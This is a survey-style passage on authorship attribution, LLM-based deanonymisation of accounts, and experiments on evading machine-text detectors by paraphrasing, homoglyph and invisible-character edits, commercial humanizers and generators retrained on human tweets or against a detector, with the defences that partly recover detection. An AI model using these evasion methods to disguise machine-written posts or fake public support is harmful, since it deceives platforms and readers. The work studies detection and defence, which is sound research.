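Khan and colleagues also simulated enforcing bans. They took 100 accounts with 100 posts each and tried to find their later posts among 5,000 accounts from the same subreddit, each with four posts. The model used only the text and hour of the posts. At the threshold where both error rates are equal, it missed 13% of the true matches and accepted 13% of the false ones. Each banned account would therefore match about 660 innocent accounts. The error rate fell as the new accounts supplied more posts, but a platform that wants to catch a banned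 user early has few posts to use.

Newer embeddings carry over better to unfamiliar material. The Universal Authorship Representation, which Rivera-Soto and colleagues introduced in 2021, can link authors in domains absent from its training data. But according to *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023), which examines this representation, it may be impossible to separate style from topic completely, so two accounts can still look alike because they discuss the same things.

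### Linking accounts with language models

Language models can also use facts people disclose about themselves to identify them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) describe a four-step procedure in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. A model first summarises an account's posts, noting details such as occupation, location, interests and writing style. The procedure then converts the summaries into embeddings and searches for the most similar candidates. Next, a model compares the best candidates in detail and picks one. Finally, it estimates its confidence so that the user can discard doubtful matches.

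They tested this on users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, after removing the links and other direct identifiers. At 99% precision, meaning 99 of 100 proposed matches are correct, the procedure found 45.1% of the profiles. An older method adapted from work on film ratings found 0.1%. Most of the gain came from the detailed comparison, since searching by embeddings alone found 4.4%. At the same precision, the procedure found only 2.8% of matches when linking the same person's activity in different film communities on Reddit.

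Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who advertise their LinkedIn profile are easier to identify than people who are hiding. Still, the attack has become cheap. In a separate experiment, an agent with web search identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users who advertised their profile, at 90% precision and for between one and four dollars each. Changing one's sentence structure does not protect against this kind of search if the posts still mention an employer and a home town.

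*De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (2026) addresses a harder case, with tens of thousands of possible authors and no labelled samples of their writing, as in anonymous peer review at large AI conferences.

### What happens when people disguise their writing

Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt ran the best-known experiment on deliberate disguise. They recruited writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 45 of 100 submissions that followed the instructions. Each writer supplied about 6,500 words of earlier formal writing, such as school essays or work reports, and then wrote two new passages of about 500 words each. In the first, an obfuscation passage, they described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style. For the second, an imitation passage, they read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and described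 their own day in its style. The task took an average of about an hour, and few if any participants knew anything about stylometry.

The experiment used three attribution methods: a neural network with nine simple measures such as sentence length, a method based on which synonyms a writer chooses, and a standard classifier with 557 features, including letter frequencies and function words. Brennan and colleagues trained each method on the earlier writing of 5 to 40 people and then used it to attribute the new passages.

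Obfuscation reduced all three methods to roughly the level of guessing, though the 557-feature classifier stayed somewhat above it. Peersman, Edwards and colleagues (2022), who survey work on the same texts, report that accuracy fell from over 80% to under 10% with forty candidates. Imitation also worked, and up to 67% of the imitations passed as McCarthy's, depending on the method. The 557-feature classifier was about half as easy to fool as the others. Participants mostly wrote shorter sentences and used simpler words, and several said they had tried to "dumb down" their writing.

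The design probably exaggerates the effect of the disguise. To measure normal accuracy, the experimenters cut each person's existing documents into 500-word passages, trained on some and tested on others. Passages from the same essay could appear in both the training and test sets, which makes attribution easier. The disguised passages were also on a new topic and in a new genre. Nobody wrote an undisguised description of a neighbourhood for comparison, so part of the fall in accuracy may reflect the change of subject.

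Repeat studies using other methods found that disguise was less effective. Juola and Vescovi tried 160 combinations of features and algorithms on an earlier set of twelve writers and generally identified who wrote the obfuscated texts more often than chance. Wang and colleagues returned to the 45 writers in 2022 and rescaled the 557 features properly. According to Wang's survey, the classifier then named the right author of an obfuscated passage about 35% of the time among five candidates and 15% among forty, compared with 20% and 2.5% by guessing. Disguise still removed most of the classifier's accuracy, but the texts retained some usable evidence of who wrote them.

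The amount of known text also matters. Almishari and colleagues paid people to rewrite other people's Yelp reviews, which lowered attribution accuracy from 95% to 55% among forty candidates. Among 1,000 candidates, the classifier still identified the right author 10% of the time. Wang thinks this disguise worked less well than the one in the experiment with 45 writers mainly because the classifier had almost 15,000 words of known writing per person, about twice as much. The methods also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

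### Automatic obfuscators

In 2006, Kacmarcik and Gamon asked in *Obfuscating Document Stylometry to Preserve Author Anonymity* how much editing it takes to mislead an attribution method. For the disputed Federalist Papers, 14 changes per thousand words made a standard method attribute the essays to Alexander Hamilton instead of James Madison. However, the researchers changed only the word counts given to the classifier, not the essays themselves. Someone who wanted the same result would still have had to write readable sentences with those counts.

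A technique called unmasking also defeated the disguise in the altered papers. It trains a classifier to tell two long texts apart, removes the features the classifier relies on most, retrains it and repeats this several times. Accuracy falls slowly if different people wrote the texts, because they differ in many ways, but it collapses once the telltale words are removed if one person wrote both texts and changed little else. A shallow disguise can therefore defeat a single test while leaving most of the author's habits in place.

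Round-trip translation is an easy way to change a whole text. Brennan and colleagues translated passages into German or Japanese and back. The synonym method's accuracy fell only from 84.5% to 75% after translation through both languages, while the other two methods fell from about 65% to between 44% and 59% after translation through one. Some sentences came back as nonsense. One from *The Road* became "Remember that the things that you are dead set on always there". Machine translation has improved greatly since 2012, so these results tell us little about rewriting by a current language model.

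From 2016 to 2018, PAN, a series of text forensics competitions, invited teams to build programs that automatically disguise writing to defeat the authorship verification programs from its earlier competitions. One 2016 entry moves measures such as sentence length and punctuation towards the average of a large collection. A 2017 entry swaps contractions and full forms, deletes some bracketed remarks and substitutes synonyms. Mutant-X, a later system from outside PAN, tries many word substitutions and keeps those that most confuse an attribution classifier while preserving the meaning.

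These tools often fail even to hide the author. Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020), in *A Girl Has A Name*, ran all three on essays from the 45-writer collection and on blog posts. Only 59 of the 127 obfuscated essays and 184 of the 571 blog posts escaped an attribution classifier. Gröndahl and Asokan (2019), in their survey *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, conclude that no automatic method of the time could reliably hide an author without damaging the meaning. An obfuscator tuned against one classifier may also fail against another, though Haroon and colleagues reduced this problem in 2021 by tuning against several at once.

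### Recognising and undoing a disguise

An investigator who cannot name the author may still be able to tell that someone has disguised the text. Automatic obfuscators tend to insert words that fit their context badly, so obfuscated text contains more improbable words than the original. Mahmood and colleagues used the language models BERT and GPT-2 to calculate the probability of each word, and trained classifiers on the resulting patterns. The best detectors reached an average F1 score of 0.87. F1 combines precision with the share of disguised texts found, and has a maximum of 1.

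This average somewhat overstates the detectors' performance, because Mahmood and colleagues tried 160 designs and picked the best one separately for each of four datasets. Those results ranged from 0.77 to 0.95, while half of the designs averaged 0.72 or less. The detectors' average error rate also varied by obfuscator. It was 7% for the 2017 competition entry, 48% for the 2016 entry and 72% for Mutant-X, so the detectors would usually have missed a writer who used Mutant-X.

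These obfuscators make text less predictable, so running machine text through them might make it look more human to a token-probability detector such as Binoculars. The platform would then need a second detector to look for signs of obfuscation.

People who disguise their writing also leave traces. Patrick Juola classified texts by the twelve earlier writers and recognised five of six deceptive documents, but he also misclassified six of 28 honest ones (21%) as deceptive, according to Peersman and colleagues. Gröndahl and Asokan doubt that anyone can build a general detector of disguise, because each method leaves different traces and researchers have tested only a few. Simplified prose is also a weak sign of deception, since many honest people write short sentences with plain words.

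The other way to counter disguise is to train the attribution method on disguised text. In *A Girl Has A Name, And It's*, Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022) took 100 posts from each of 15 bloggers, trained a classifier on 80 of each blogger's posts and tested it on the other 20. The table shows how often the classifier named the right blogger. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

| Training texts | Original posts | Posts altered by the 2017 competition entry | Posts altered by Mutant-X |
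|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 76.7% | 50.7% | 44.3% |
| Posts altered by either obfuscator | not listed | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| Posts altered by the same obfuscator as the test posts | not listed | 68.6% | 75.7% |

An attributor who knows that the obfuscator is Mutant-X regains nearly all the lost accuracy. Mutant-X changes everyone's writing in similar ways, so a classifier trained on its output can learn which individual habits survive. If the attributor assumes the wrong obfuscator, accuracy falls by up to 20 points from the normal level, but it is still no worse than after training on original posts alone.

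Zhai and colleagues could run the obfuscators themselves and produce as much disguised training text as they liked. This made attribution easier than it would be in most real cases, because an investigator cannot generate such text when the obfuscation method is private or when a person improvises the disguise.

### Keeping up a disguise over many texts

Nobody in these experiments had to keep up a disguise for long. The 45 writers each produced one obfuscated passage and one imitation, and the classifiers judged each passage separately. The tests of automatic obfuscators used more documents but also did not combine an author's disguised documents into one decision. Wang argues that style is habitual and that people would struggle to stay anonymous in the long run by changing it by hand. This argument is plausible, but it is not an experimental result. Wang also notes that researchers had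 not tested manual disguise against verification, the task most like comparing an account with its own history.

Pooling several passages by one disguised writer could make the author much easier to identify. A rough estimate starts from the 15% accuracy on obfuscated passages among forty candidates and assumes that wrong guesses are spread evenly over the other 39 people. An investigator who has 20 passages and picks the candidate the classifier names most often would be right about 52% of the time, counting ties as failures. With 50 passages, which a blogger might write in a few months, this would rise to 88%.

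The calculation depends on the errors being independent, which there is reason to doubt. Brennan and colleagues noticed that the classifiers often attributed obfuscated passages to the same few people, whose ordinary style apparently resembled a typical disguise. Pooling a writer's texts exposes a disguise that varies or slips. But if the disguise resembles one candidate's style in every text, that candidate will collect most of the votes, and more text will strengthen the case against the wrong person.

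Real cases do little to show which is more common. An American man wrote the blog "A Gay Girl in Damascus" while posing as a Syrian woman, and later analysis found that the blog strongly resembled his other writing. But investigators had already exposed him by other means, and inventing a persona is different from deliberately changing one's style. Such a collection of cases would also leave out people whose disguise continued to succeed.

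### One model behind many accounts

A machine doesn't get tired or careless, so it will disguise its thousandth post as well as its first. Investigators who wait for a human writer to slip would find no such lapses, and the disguise becomes another constant shift in style across all the posts.

The same consistency may help a platform that compares accounts. Daniel Domscheit-Berg, a former spokesman for WikiLeaks, wrote that stylometry would have revealed the same two people behind all the project's press releases and correspondence, although WikiLeaks claimed to have many more volunteers. Similarly, if one model writes for a hundred accounts and keeps a recognisable style, account linking could give a platform the evidence it needs to pool their posts.

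A shared style is weaker evidence that one operator runs two accounts when the text is machine-written. Two accounts that share a human style probably share an author, but two that share the style of a popular language model may belong to strangers who both use it. Linking accounts by style can then support the conclusion that a machine wrote for both, but showing that one operator runs them takes other evidence, such as coordinated timing. An operator can also have the model imitate a different style for each account, and linking then works only if some trace of the model survives the imitation.

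Linking accounts by the facts they disclose has a different weakness, because an operator can invent a separate job, home town and set of interests for each account. Honest people who write under a pseudonym draw on the same life in all their posts and reveal details of it over the years. The methods of Lermen and colleagues may therefore be better at exposing real people who want privacy than at linking invented personas.

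## Experiments on single texts under attack

Most researchers who study whether a model's style can still be detected after its text is altered test one text at a time. They alter machine-written texts and count how many a detector still catches. The attacks below need at most a second model, a paid service or samples of human writing. None requires access to the detector. Training a generator against a detector's scores does require access, and researchers have also tested that attack on pooled texts.

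### Paraphrasing and the retrieval defence

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, built a model that rewords whole paragraphs. They had GPT-2 continue Wikipedia passages, reworded each continuation once, and set every detector to flag 1% of human texts. DetectGPT, the predecessor of Fast-DetectGPT, caught 70.3% of the continuations before rewording and 4.6% after the strongest rewording. A watermark detector's rate fell from 100% to 57.2%. Some detection rates were already low before rewording. GPTZero caught 13.9% of the GPT-2 texts, and DetectGPT caught none of the continuations by the larger GPT-3.5.

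They also proposed a defence that compares content rather than style. The company that runs a model stores everything the model writes. To check a text, the company searches this database for the most similar passage and flags the text if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Rewording mostly keeps the content, so a reworded passage usually still matches the stored original. With 15 million stored passages and a 1% false positive rate, the search caught 97.3% of reworded book passages and 80.4% of reworded Wikipedia passages.

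Only the model's owner can run such a search, and it finds nothing if the text came from another company's model or from an open model on the writer's computer. The owner has to keep every user's output, which Krishna and colleagues estimated at 5 terabytes a month for ChatGPT, and a public search tool could leak information about what other users generated. A larger database also contains more chance matches. On Wikipedia text, the search caught 90.0% with one million stored passages, almost ten points more than with 15 million. It caught fewer than a quarter of reworded passages of 20 tokens, and the detection rate levelled off only at around 50 tokens, so many social media posts would be too short. Ghosal and colleagues cite an experiment in which five rounds of rewording cut retrieval accuracy by 75%, though it is unclear whether the texts kept their meaning.

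### Small edits and the statistics they disturb

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 detectors on more than six million texts by 11 models, using 11 attacks that ranged from British spelling to the paraphraser of Krishna and colleagues. Different attacks defeated different detectors. Replacing some letters with look-alikes from other alphabets cut the detection rate of Originality, a commercial detector, from 85.0% to 9.3%, but left GPTZero's at about 66%. Paraphrasing raised Originality's rate to 96.7%. Dugan and colleagues suspect that some alterations make a text more like the detector's training data. An attacker who does not know which detector is in use may therefore make a text easier to detect.

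An attacker can also reduce detection without editing the finished text. Generation settings that discourage repetition lowered detection by up to 38 points.

*NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) measured how the character edits work. Readers can't tell a Latin letter from its look-alike, but the two are encoded differently, so a language model's tokenizer splits the altered words into fragments. The edited texts contained 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens as the originals, and the scoring models gave most of these tokens low probabilities. Look-alike letters raised the average Binoculars ratio of machine text from 0.80 to 0.93, well into the human range. Swapping words for less probable synonyms also raises the ratio. A paraphraser replaces nearly all the generator's word choices with choices based on its own probabilities.

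Character edits are easy to undo. Cui and colleagues converted look-alike letters to ordinary ones and deleted invisible characters before scoring. At a 0.1% false positive rate, this raised Binoculars' detection rate from 4.2% to 56.3% on texts with look-alike letters, and from 2.0% to 62.0% on texts with invisible characters. The cleaning step added no false positives among 7,521 human texts. It does not help against synonyms or paraphrases, which contain only ordinary letters.

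### Why results at 5% do not carry over to 0.1%

Dugan and colleagues let each detector flag 5% of human texts as machine-written, while Cui and colleagues allowed only 0.1%. Both ran Binoculars on texts from the same benchmark, so their results can be compared.

| Alteration | Machine texts caught at 5% false positives | Machine texts caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 75.5% |
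| Paraphrase | 80.3% | 45.9% |
| Synonyms | 43.5% | 14.5% |
| Look-alike letters | 37.7% | 4.2% |

The stricter threshold lowers the detection rate by four points on unaltered text but by 34 on paraphrased text, so the middle column alone makes Binoculars look resistant to paraphrasing. The figures in the last column are based on about 50 texts each and could easily be off by ten points, but the drop for paraphrases is much larger than that.

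An invented example shows why this happens. Human scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the threshold is 1.64 for 5% false positives and 3.09 for 0.1%. If unaltered machine texts average 4 with the same spread, the detector catches 99% of them at the loose threshold and 82% at the strict one. If an attack lowers the machine average to 2.5, the detector still catches 80% at the loose threshold but only 28% at the strict one. The attack lowers detection by 19 points at the loose threshold and 54 at the strict one because the strict threshold was already closer to the machine average.

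Strict thresholds are also hard to set. Cui and colleagues used 3,000 human texts for this, so the three highest scores among them largely determine the 0.1% threshold. When they set Fast-DetectGPT's threshold this way, it flagged 21 of the 7,521 other human texts, almost three times the intended rate. Some detectors cannot reach a low false positive rate at all. In tests by Dugan and colleagues, the commercial detector ZeroGPT never got below 16.9%.

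### Rewording that does not help the writer

Machine text often remains easy to detect after an ordinary language model rewords it. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, used 1,800 human texts (news, stories and web pages) and four small open models. For each human text, a model wrote its own version, reworded that version, and separately reworded the human original. The table shows the detection rates at a 1% false positive rate.

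| Text | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 91.2% | 93.5% |
| Written by the model, then reworded by the same model | 78.3% | 83.0% |
| Written by a person, then reworded by the model | 30.8% | 15.1% |

A student who asks the same model to rephrase its essay gains little, since the new wording comes from the same probabilities as the old. The last row shows a much larger effect, but whether it counts as a failure depends on how one defines machine-written text, because the model wrote the sentences from content a person supplied. Perrone and Romano treat this as ordinary assisted writing, not an attack.

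In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a small model reworded 200 ChatGPT answers from each of two collections. Light rewording never lowered any detector's AUROC. After heavier rewording, which aimed to remove typical machine phrasing, every detector still had an AUROC of at least 0.857 on one of the collections. But the heavier rewording moved many scores close to the fixed threshold of 0.5, so verdicts became less reliable even though AUROC stayed high.

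### Commercial rewording tools

Companies sell services, often called humanizers, that reword machine text to get it past detectors. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested one on 642 published English abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Half came from 2013–2015, before modern language models were available, and half from 2023–2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced three versions of each abstract: one reworded from the abstract alone, one reworded with access to the article, and one written from the article alone. The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero scored all versions, and a text counted as flagged at a score of 0.50 or more. Karr and colleagues then ran the versions through the humanizer Undetectable AI and scored them again.

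The table gives the share of machine versions that each detector missed. The ranges cover the two periods.

| Version | Missed by Pangram | Missed by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| New abstract written from the article | 2.6–2.7% | 14.9–15.7% |
| Abstract reworded with the article at hand | 17.9–19.9% | 48.8–54.6% |
| Abstract reworded on its own | 19.9–35.6% | 51.5–62.4% |
| All three, after the rewording service | 96.6–98.5% | 96.0–96.1% |

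Only Pangram came close to catching every fully synthetic abstract, but both detectors failed almost completely after the service reworded the texts. A cautious threshold does not explain the misses before rewording. Lowering the threshold might not fix the misses after rewording either, because Pangram's average score on the reworded recent abstracts was 0.03 to 0.04, which leaves little room to lower it. The two detectors also ranked texts similarly before rewording (a rank correlation of about 0.73) but hardly agreed afterwards (0.10 to 0.19).

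Neither detector flagged any of the 306 original abstracts from 2013–2015. With a sample this small, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 1%.

These results concern one service in one configuration. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) found large differences between services. They analysed a public leaderboard from October 2026, for which 11 commercial services each reworded 33 machine-written texts, including essays, business e-mails and news articles. Seven commercial detectors then rated how likely each text was to be human-written. The average rating ranged from 0.13 to 0.96, depending on the service. The lowest was for Undetectable AI, which had evaded Pangram and GPTZero in the test on abstracts.

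The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the experiments used different genres and detectors, and perhaps different versions of the service. Detector companies can also buy a service's output and train on it, which would make any evasion rate short-lived. Neither experiment shows whether this happened. Given both results, it is unsafe to assume either that a paid service will evade a particular detector or that the detector will catch its output.

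Bao, Rong and colleagues (2026) compared commercial rewording services with human editors in *Triospect*. They collected student essays, introductions to scientific papers, stories and news, and had six models write texts on the same subjects. Three services reworded 765 of the machine texts. Five paid editors changed more than half of the wording in another 250, and language models reworded the rest, sometimes with a human text to imitate. Overall, the share of machine texts that Fast-DetectGPT detected at a 1% false positive rate fell from 81% to 31%. The commercial services caused most of this drop. The detector still performed well on the hand-edited texts, though the editors cost about $8 per text and the services about 65 cents.

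### What an evader gives up

Rewording can damage the text. Wang and colleagues used an automatic checker to see whether numbers, names and passages in quotation marks survived. Each of the 11 services changed or dropped at least one such item in 35–65% of the texts that contained any. Many of the altered quotations were only sample phrases or questions, where a change does no harm. When only numbers and names are counted, the services altered 11–58% of the texts. The checker wrongly reported some changes and missed others. In one text, advice to rest two or three days before an event became advice to take it easy the day before, and the checker missed this because the number 2 appeared elsewhere.

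Rewording can evade detectors without altering this many facts. Services that evaded detectors better tended to alter more facts, but the correlation (−0.46 between facts kept and evasion) was too uncertain to rule out chance. Even the service that was least successful at evasion altered facts in 55% of the texts. An open rewording model with 12 billion parameters lost at most 2.8% of the numbers and 1.1% of the names in US government texts, although it reworded most quotations despite instructions not to.

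Earlier measurements suggested that attacks preserved more of the original meaning. Krishna and colleagues found that, by an automatic measure, 88–99% of their paraphrases were as close to the original as typical human paraphrases are to each other. Such measures compare general content and can miss a wrong date. The paraphrases were also somewhat worse as continuations of their passages. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the abstracts kept their scientific meaning, but found that the service made them longer, from 180 to 229 words on average, and their vocabulary less varied.

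Crude edits can introduce obvious errors. One attack that shuffles digits left a machine-written recipe with "3/0 cup" of barbecue sauce. How much such errors matter depends on the text's purpose. A wrong figure may expose a student, but it is less of a risk for someone who posts hundreds of political opinions, because those posts contain few facts.

### Generators retrained on human posts

In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) took the position of a reasonably capable group that wants to fake public support. They collected 11,000 English-language Twitter posts written by humans before March 2022 on 11 disputed topics, such as abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. They then generated 505,159 posts with four models, both as supplied and after further training on 800 or 2,000 unrelated human tweets. This training took ten minutes to three hours and cost 3 cents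 to $26 per model. It was intended only to make the style realistic, not to evade any detector.

The table shows accuracy on equal numbers of human and machine posts, so guessing would give 50%. The middle column is a best case for the detector, because the classifier was trained on labelled output from the same generator it has to recognise. GPTZero, in the last column, had no such training.

| Generator | Classifier trained on that generator's posts | GPTZero |
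|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as supplied | 99.9% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o retrained on 800 tweets | 72.3% | 50.1% |
| GPT-4o retrained on 2,000 tweets | 71.6% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B as supplied | 99.0% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B retrained on 2,000 tweets | 83.8% | 49.8% |

After retraining, the smaller Llama model was easier to detect than GPT-4o, but GPTZero did no better than chance on either. People did little better in a test with 250 participants, correctly judging 53.9% of posts when the machine posts came from the retrained GPT-4o, compared with 61.2% when they came from the ordinary one.

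The retrained models' posts were closer to human posts in almost every feature that Dawkins and colleagues measured. The ordinary GPT-4o wrote long tweets full of emojis and hardly ever addressed another user by name, but retraining removed most of these tendencies.

A platform would not have the attacker's private model. Dawkins and colleagues conclude that detection is not feasible in that case with the methods they tested, even with access to closely related models, but their figures support a somewhat milder conclusion. A classifier trained on the ordinary GPT-4o was useless against the version retrained on 2,000 tweets (50.5%). One trained on the version retrained on 800 tweets reached 69.4%, close to the 71.9% for a classifier trained on the 2,000-tweet version itself in the same experiment. Even one trained on a retrained Llama model reached 67.0%. A defender could therefore recover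 some of the signal by retraining models of its own. However, the test was generous, because all the retrained models had learned from the same collection of tweets. An accuracy of 67% to 72% is also far too low for judging single posts. Whether it would be enough for whole accounts depends on how far the errors average out across an account's posts.

### How much detectors can regain

Developers can train detectors on altered text. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on about 1.5 million texts, a third of them from RAID. They submitted several versions to RAID's hidden test, whose labels only the RAID project can see. At a 1% false positive rate, a version trained without character edits caught 79.5% of machine-written texts. Training on edited texts raised this to 93.8%, and cleaning up look-alike and invisible characters before scoring raised it to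 96.6%. At a 5% false positive rate, the final version caught 99.0%.

Cui and colleagues also found that a trained classifier performed much better. At their threshold for 0.1% false positives, a DeBERTa model caught 82.8% of machine texts across all attacks, compared with 50.5% for Binoculars with cleaned input. Their own method, NormDetect, combines the Binoculars score with a small classifier for each kind of website text and caught 55.5%. They still prefer NormDetect because the DeBERTa model failed their safety check, which requires 95% confidence that the false positive rate is no more than 1% in every kind of text. It failed because it flagged two of 521 human reviews. Across all 7,521 human texts, the DeBERTa model flagged seven, one fewer than NormDetect.

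These successes came on attacks the developers knew in advance. RAID's hidden test uses the same generators and attacks as its training texts, and Mady and colleagues made their largest gains on the two character edits that cleaning reverses. Paraphrases remained harder to detect, with detection rates between 75.9% and 90.4% depending on the detector's version. Adding more paraphrases to the training data did not improve the best version. That version's balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of human and machine texts it classified correctly) was 83.5% on ChatGPT answers that another program had translated, summarised or paraphrased, compared with 99.7% on ordinary question-and-answer texts.

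Training on six times as many texts from RAID raised the score on RAID by half a point but lowered it on another collection by 3.4 points. A detector can therefore get better at handling a benchmark's attacks while getting worse at recognising machine text elsewhere. Scores at a 1% false positive rate also varied by more than ten points across three training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

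Detectors trained on reworded text have done poorly against the commercial services. In tests by Bao and colleagues, the detection rate of ImBD, which was trained on model-reworded text, fell from 85% to 34% at a 1% false positive rate. This was only three points better than Fast-DetectGPT, which has no such training. RADAR, trained in competition with a paraphraser, caught 5% before the attacks and 3% after. At the looser 5% false positive rate used in RAID, it had looked robust, with paraphrasing lowering its detection rate only from 70.9% to 67.3%.

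Triospect itself needs no large training set. A language model first writes a simplified version of the text, which keeps the content but removes much of the style, and then a version on another subject, which keeps the style. Fast-DetectGPT scores the original and both versions, and a simple statistical model combines the three scores. The reasoning is that rewording changes a text's style more than its content, so the simplified version should keep traces of the machine that planned it. The method raised detection after the attacks from 31% to 44%, recovering about a quarter of the lost detection, at roughly ten times the computing time.

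Wang and colleagues had more success with Jev, a general-purpose model that picks between options and gives a probability for each. They asked it who had produced each text. On US government texts altered by the open rewording model, Jev caught 57% at a 5% false positive rate, while Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT, RADAR and an older classifier caught between 5% and 20%. However, Wang and colleagues had to use the human test texts themselves to set the threshold for that false positive rate. At its ordinary cut-off of 0.5, Jev caught 80% of the reworded texts but also attributed 24% of the human originals to a machine.

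## Experiments that pool several texts under attack

Classifiers like those of Dawkins and colleagues, which do poorly on single posts, may still work on whole accounts. Experiments that pool texts can test this, but their results depend heavily on whose texts go into each pool.

### Two texts instead of one

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their sample-size theorem on 500 passages from a news collection and 500 from Wikipedia, and had GPT-2 write a counterpart to each. They trained a simple classifier based only on which words a text contains. Its AUROC rose from 0.73 when it classified one text at a time to 0.97 when it classified two texts from the same class together.

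This is a bigger gain than two independent texts should give. If the scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.73 means that the class averages lie 0.87 standard deviations apart. Averaging two independent texts multiplies that gap by √2, which raises the AUROC only to about 0.81. Reaching 0.97 would take nine or ten texts. Chakraborty and colleagues do not explain the difference. The pairing may be one cause, because five hundred passages can form almost 125,000 pairs, which gives the classifier far more training examples, and if the same passage appears in both a training pair and a test pair, the classifier can recognise it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that pooling texts helps detection than of how much it helps.

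In a separate test, Chakraborty and colleagues reworded the machine text with an open paraphrasing model and scored it with a RoBERTa detector from OpenAI. Detection fell by about 15%, but it still improved as the texts got longer. The test varied the length of a single text, not the number of texts, so it cannot show whether errors on separate posts by one person are independent. They add that rewording did much less harm when the detector had pairs.

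The pairs were meant to be independent samples, as the theorem requires. Two news articles drawn at random usually have different authors, so a human pair in this experiment does not resemble two posts from one account.

### Many answers by one user

The SAID benchmark keeps each user's texts together. In *Who Said That?* (2023), Cui, Zhang and colleagues collected answers from Quora and from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They ran three existing detectors on the answers of 100 machine users and 100 human users per site, then replaced each answer's score with one based on all of that user's answers. The table gives the percentage of answers classified correctly. GPTZero appears only for Quora because it could not handle Chinese.

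| Detector and site | Each answer alone | Highest score of any answer | Average score | Small trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelloSimpleAI, Zhihu | 96.1 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 90.4 |
| HelloSimpleAI, Quora | 84.4 | 76.1 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| GPTZero, Quora | 89.1 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 95.3 |
| MPU, Zhihu | 93.9 | 95.7 | 97.1 | 98.2 |
| MPU, Quora | 89.3 | 90.8 | 90.3 | 92.5 |

Averaging helped every time, by 1.0 to 3.8 points. Taking the highest score, which lets a single false alarm misclassify a user as a machine, cut HelloSimpleAI's accuracy on Quora by more than eight points. The trained network learned how to combine the scores from 50 machine users and 50 human users. It gave the best results for two detectors but made the third worse.

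The gains from averaging are small for the amount of text involved. Across the whole Quora collection, machine users had an average of 49 answers each and human users 30. MPU gives only a yes-or-no label, so averaging its outputs amounts to a majority vote. On single Quora answers, it detected 74.7% of the machine-written ones. If its misses were independent, a majority vote over 49 answers would almost never label a machine user as human, and accuracy should have been close to 100% rather than the 90.3% it reached.

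Most of the remaining errors must therefore fall on particular users, whose answers MPU repeatedly misjudges. A constant offset would produce this pattern, and so would wrong labels, which SAID probably contains. SAID labelled a Zhihu user as a machine if the site's own detector had flagged more than three of the user's first ten answers, and it then labelled all of that user's answers as machine-written. On Quora, annotators labelled whole users. Someone who wrote half of their answers by hand would thus appear as an error that pooling more answers could not remove.

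Labelling by user also favours pooling, because a rule that gives one verdict per user is never penalised for missing a mixed account. Zhihu users whose answers carried no machine label counted as human, so anyone who evaded the site's detector could have been labelled human. The remaining machine users do not seem to have hidden much. Of their Zhihu answers, 76% contained numbered points or similar lists, compared with 18% of human answers, and 62% ended with a summary, compared with 9%.

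### Training a model against a detector

A direct test needs a writer who is trying to evade detection. *Language Models Optimized to Fool Detectors Still Have a Distinct Style* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025), later retitled *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, builds on an attack by Charlotte Nicks and colleagues that retrains a generator to write text a detector scores as more human. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews used the attack to train the open model Mistral-7B to write Reddit comments, once against Fast-DetectGPT and once against a detector based on style embeddings. The table gives the AUROC for single comments, as reported in the first version of their paper.

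| Model | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | Style detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B as supplied | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Trained against Fast-DetectGPT | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| Trained against the style detector | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

In the later version, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC drops from 0.65 to 0.35, while the style detector's stays at 0.96. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rate machine text as more human than human text. Anyone who knew about the attack could reverse the verdicts and get 0.65 again, but the reversed detector would fail on ordinary machine text.

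The training changed the model's word choice but did not make it write like a person. One retrained comment about a fantasy novel drops its subjects, as people do online, but ends with "A testament to George R.R. Martin's captivating narrative." Training against the style detector failed, and it made the model easier for the other two detectors to catch. Rivera Soto and colleagues attribute this to the variety of human styles. If one person writes only in capitals and another only in lower case, a model cannot imitate both at once.

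The style detector, a few-shot method that Rivera Soto and colleagues introduced in 2024, has an advantage over Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars because it compares a text with known machine examples, while they receive none. It had one example in the test above, from the model before retraining, and 100 in the pooled tests below, all from machine text that no attack had altered.

To check how much the examples matter, *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning* gives them to a detector that compares meaning instead of style. This control uses ordinary machine text and measures success by AUROC(1), the area under the curve for false positive rates up to 1%, rescaled so that guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. With five examples, an embedding that captures meaning reached 0.62, while the older style embeddings reached 0.84 to 0.89, so examples alone are not enough. The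 style embeddings still need several examples, since with only one they scored 0.58 to 0.61, below the 0.69 that Binoculars achieved with none.

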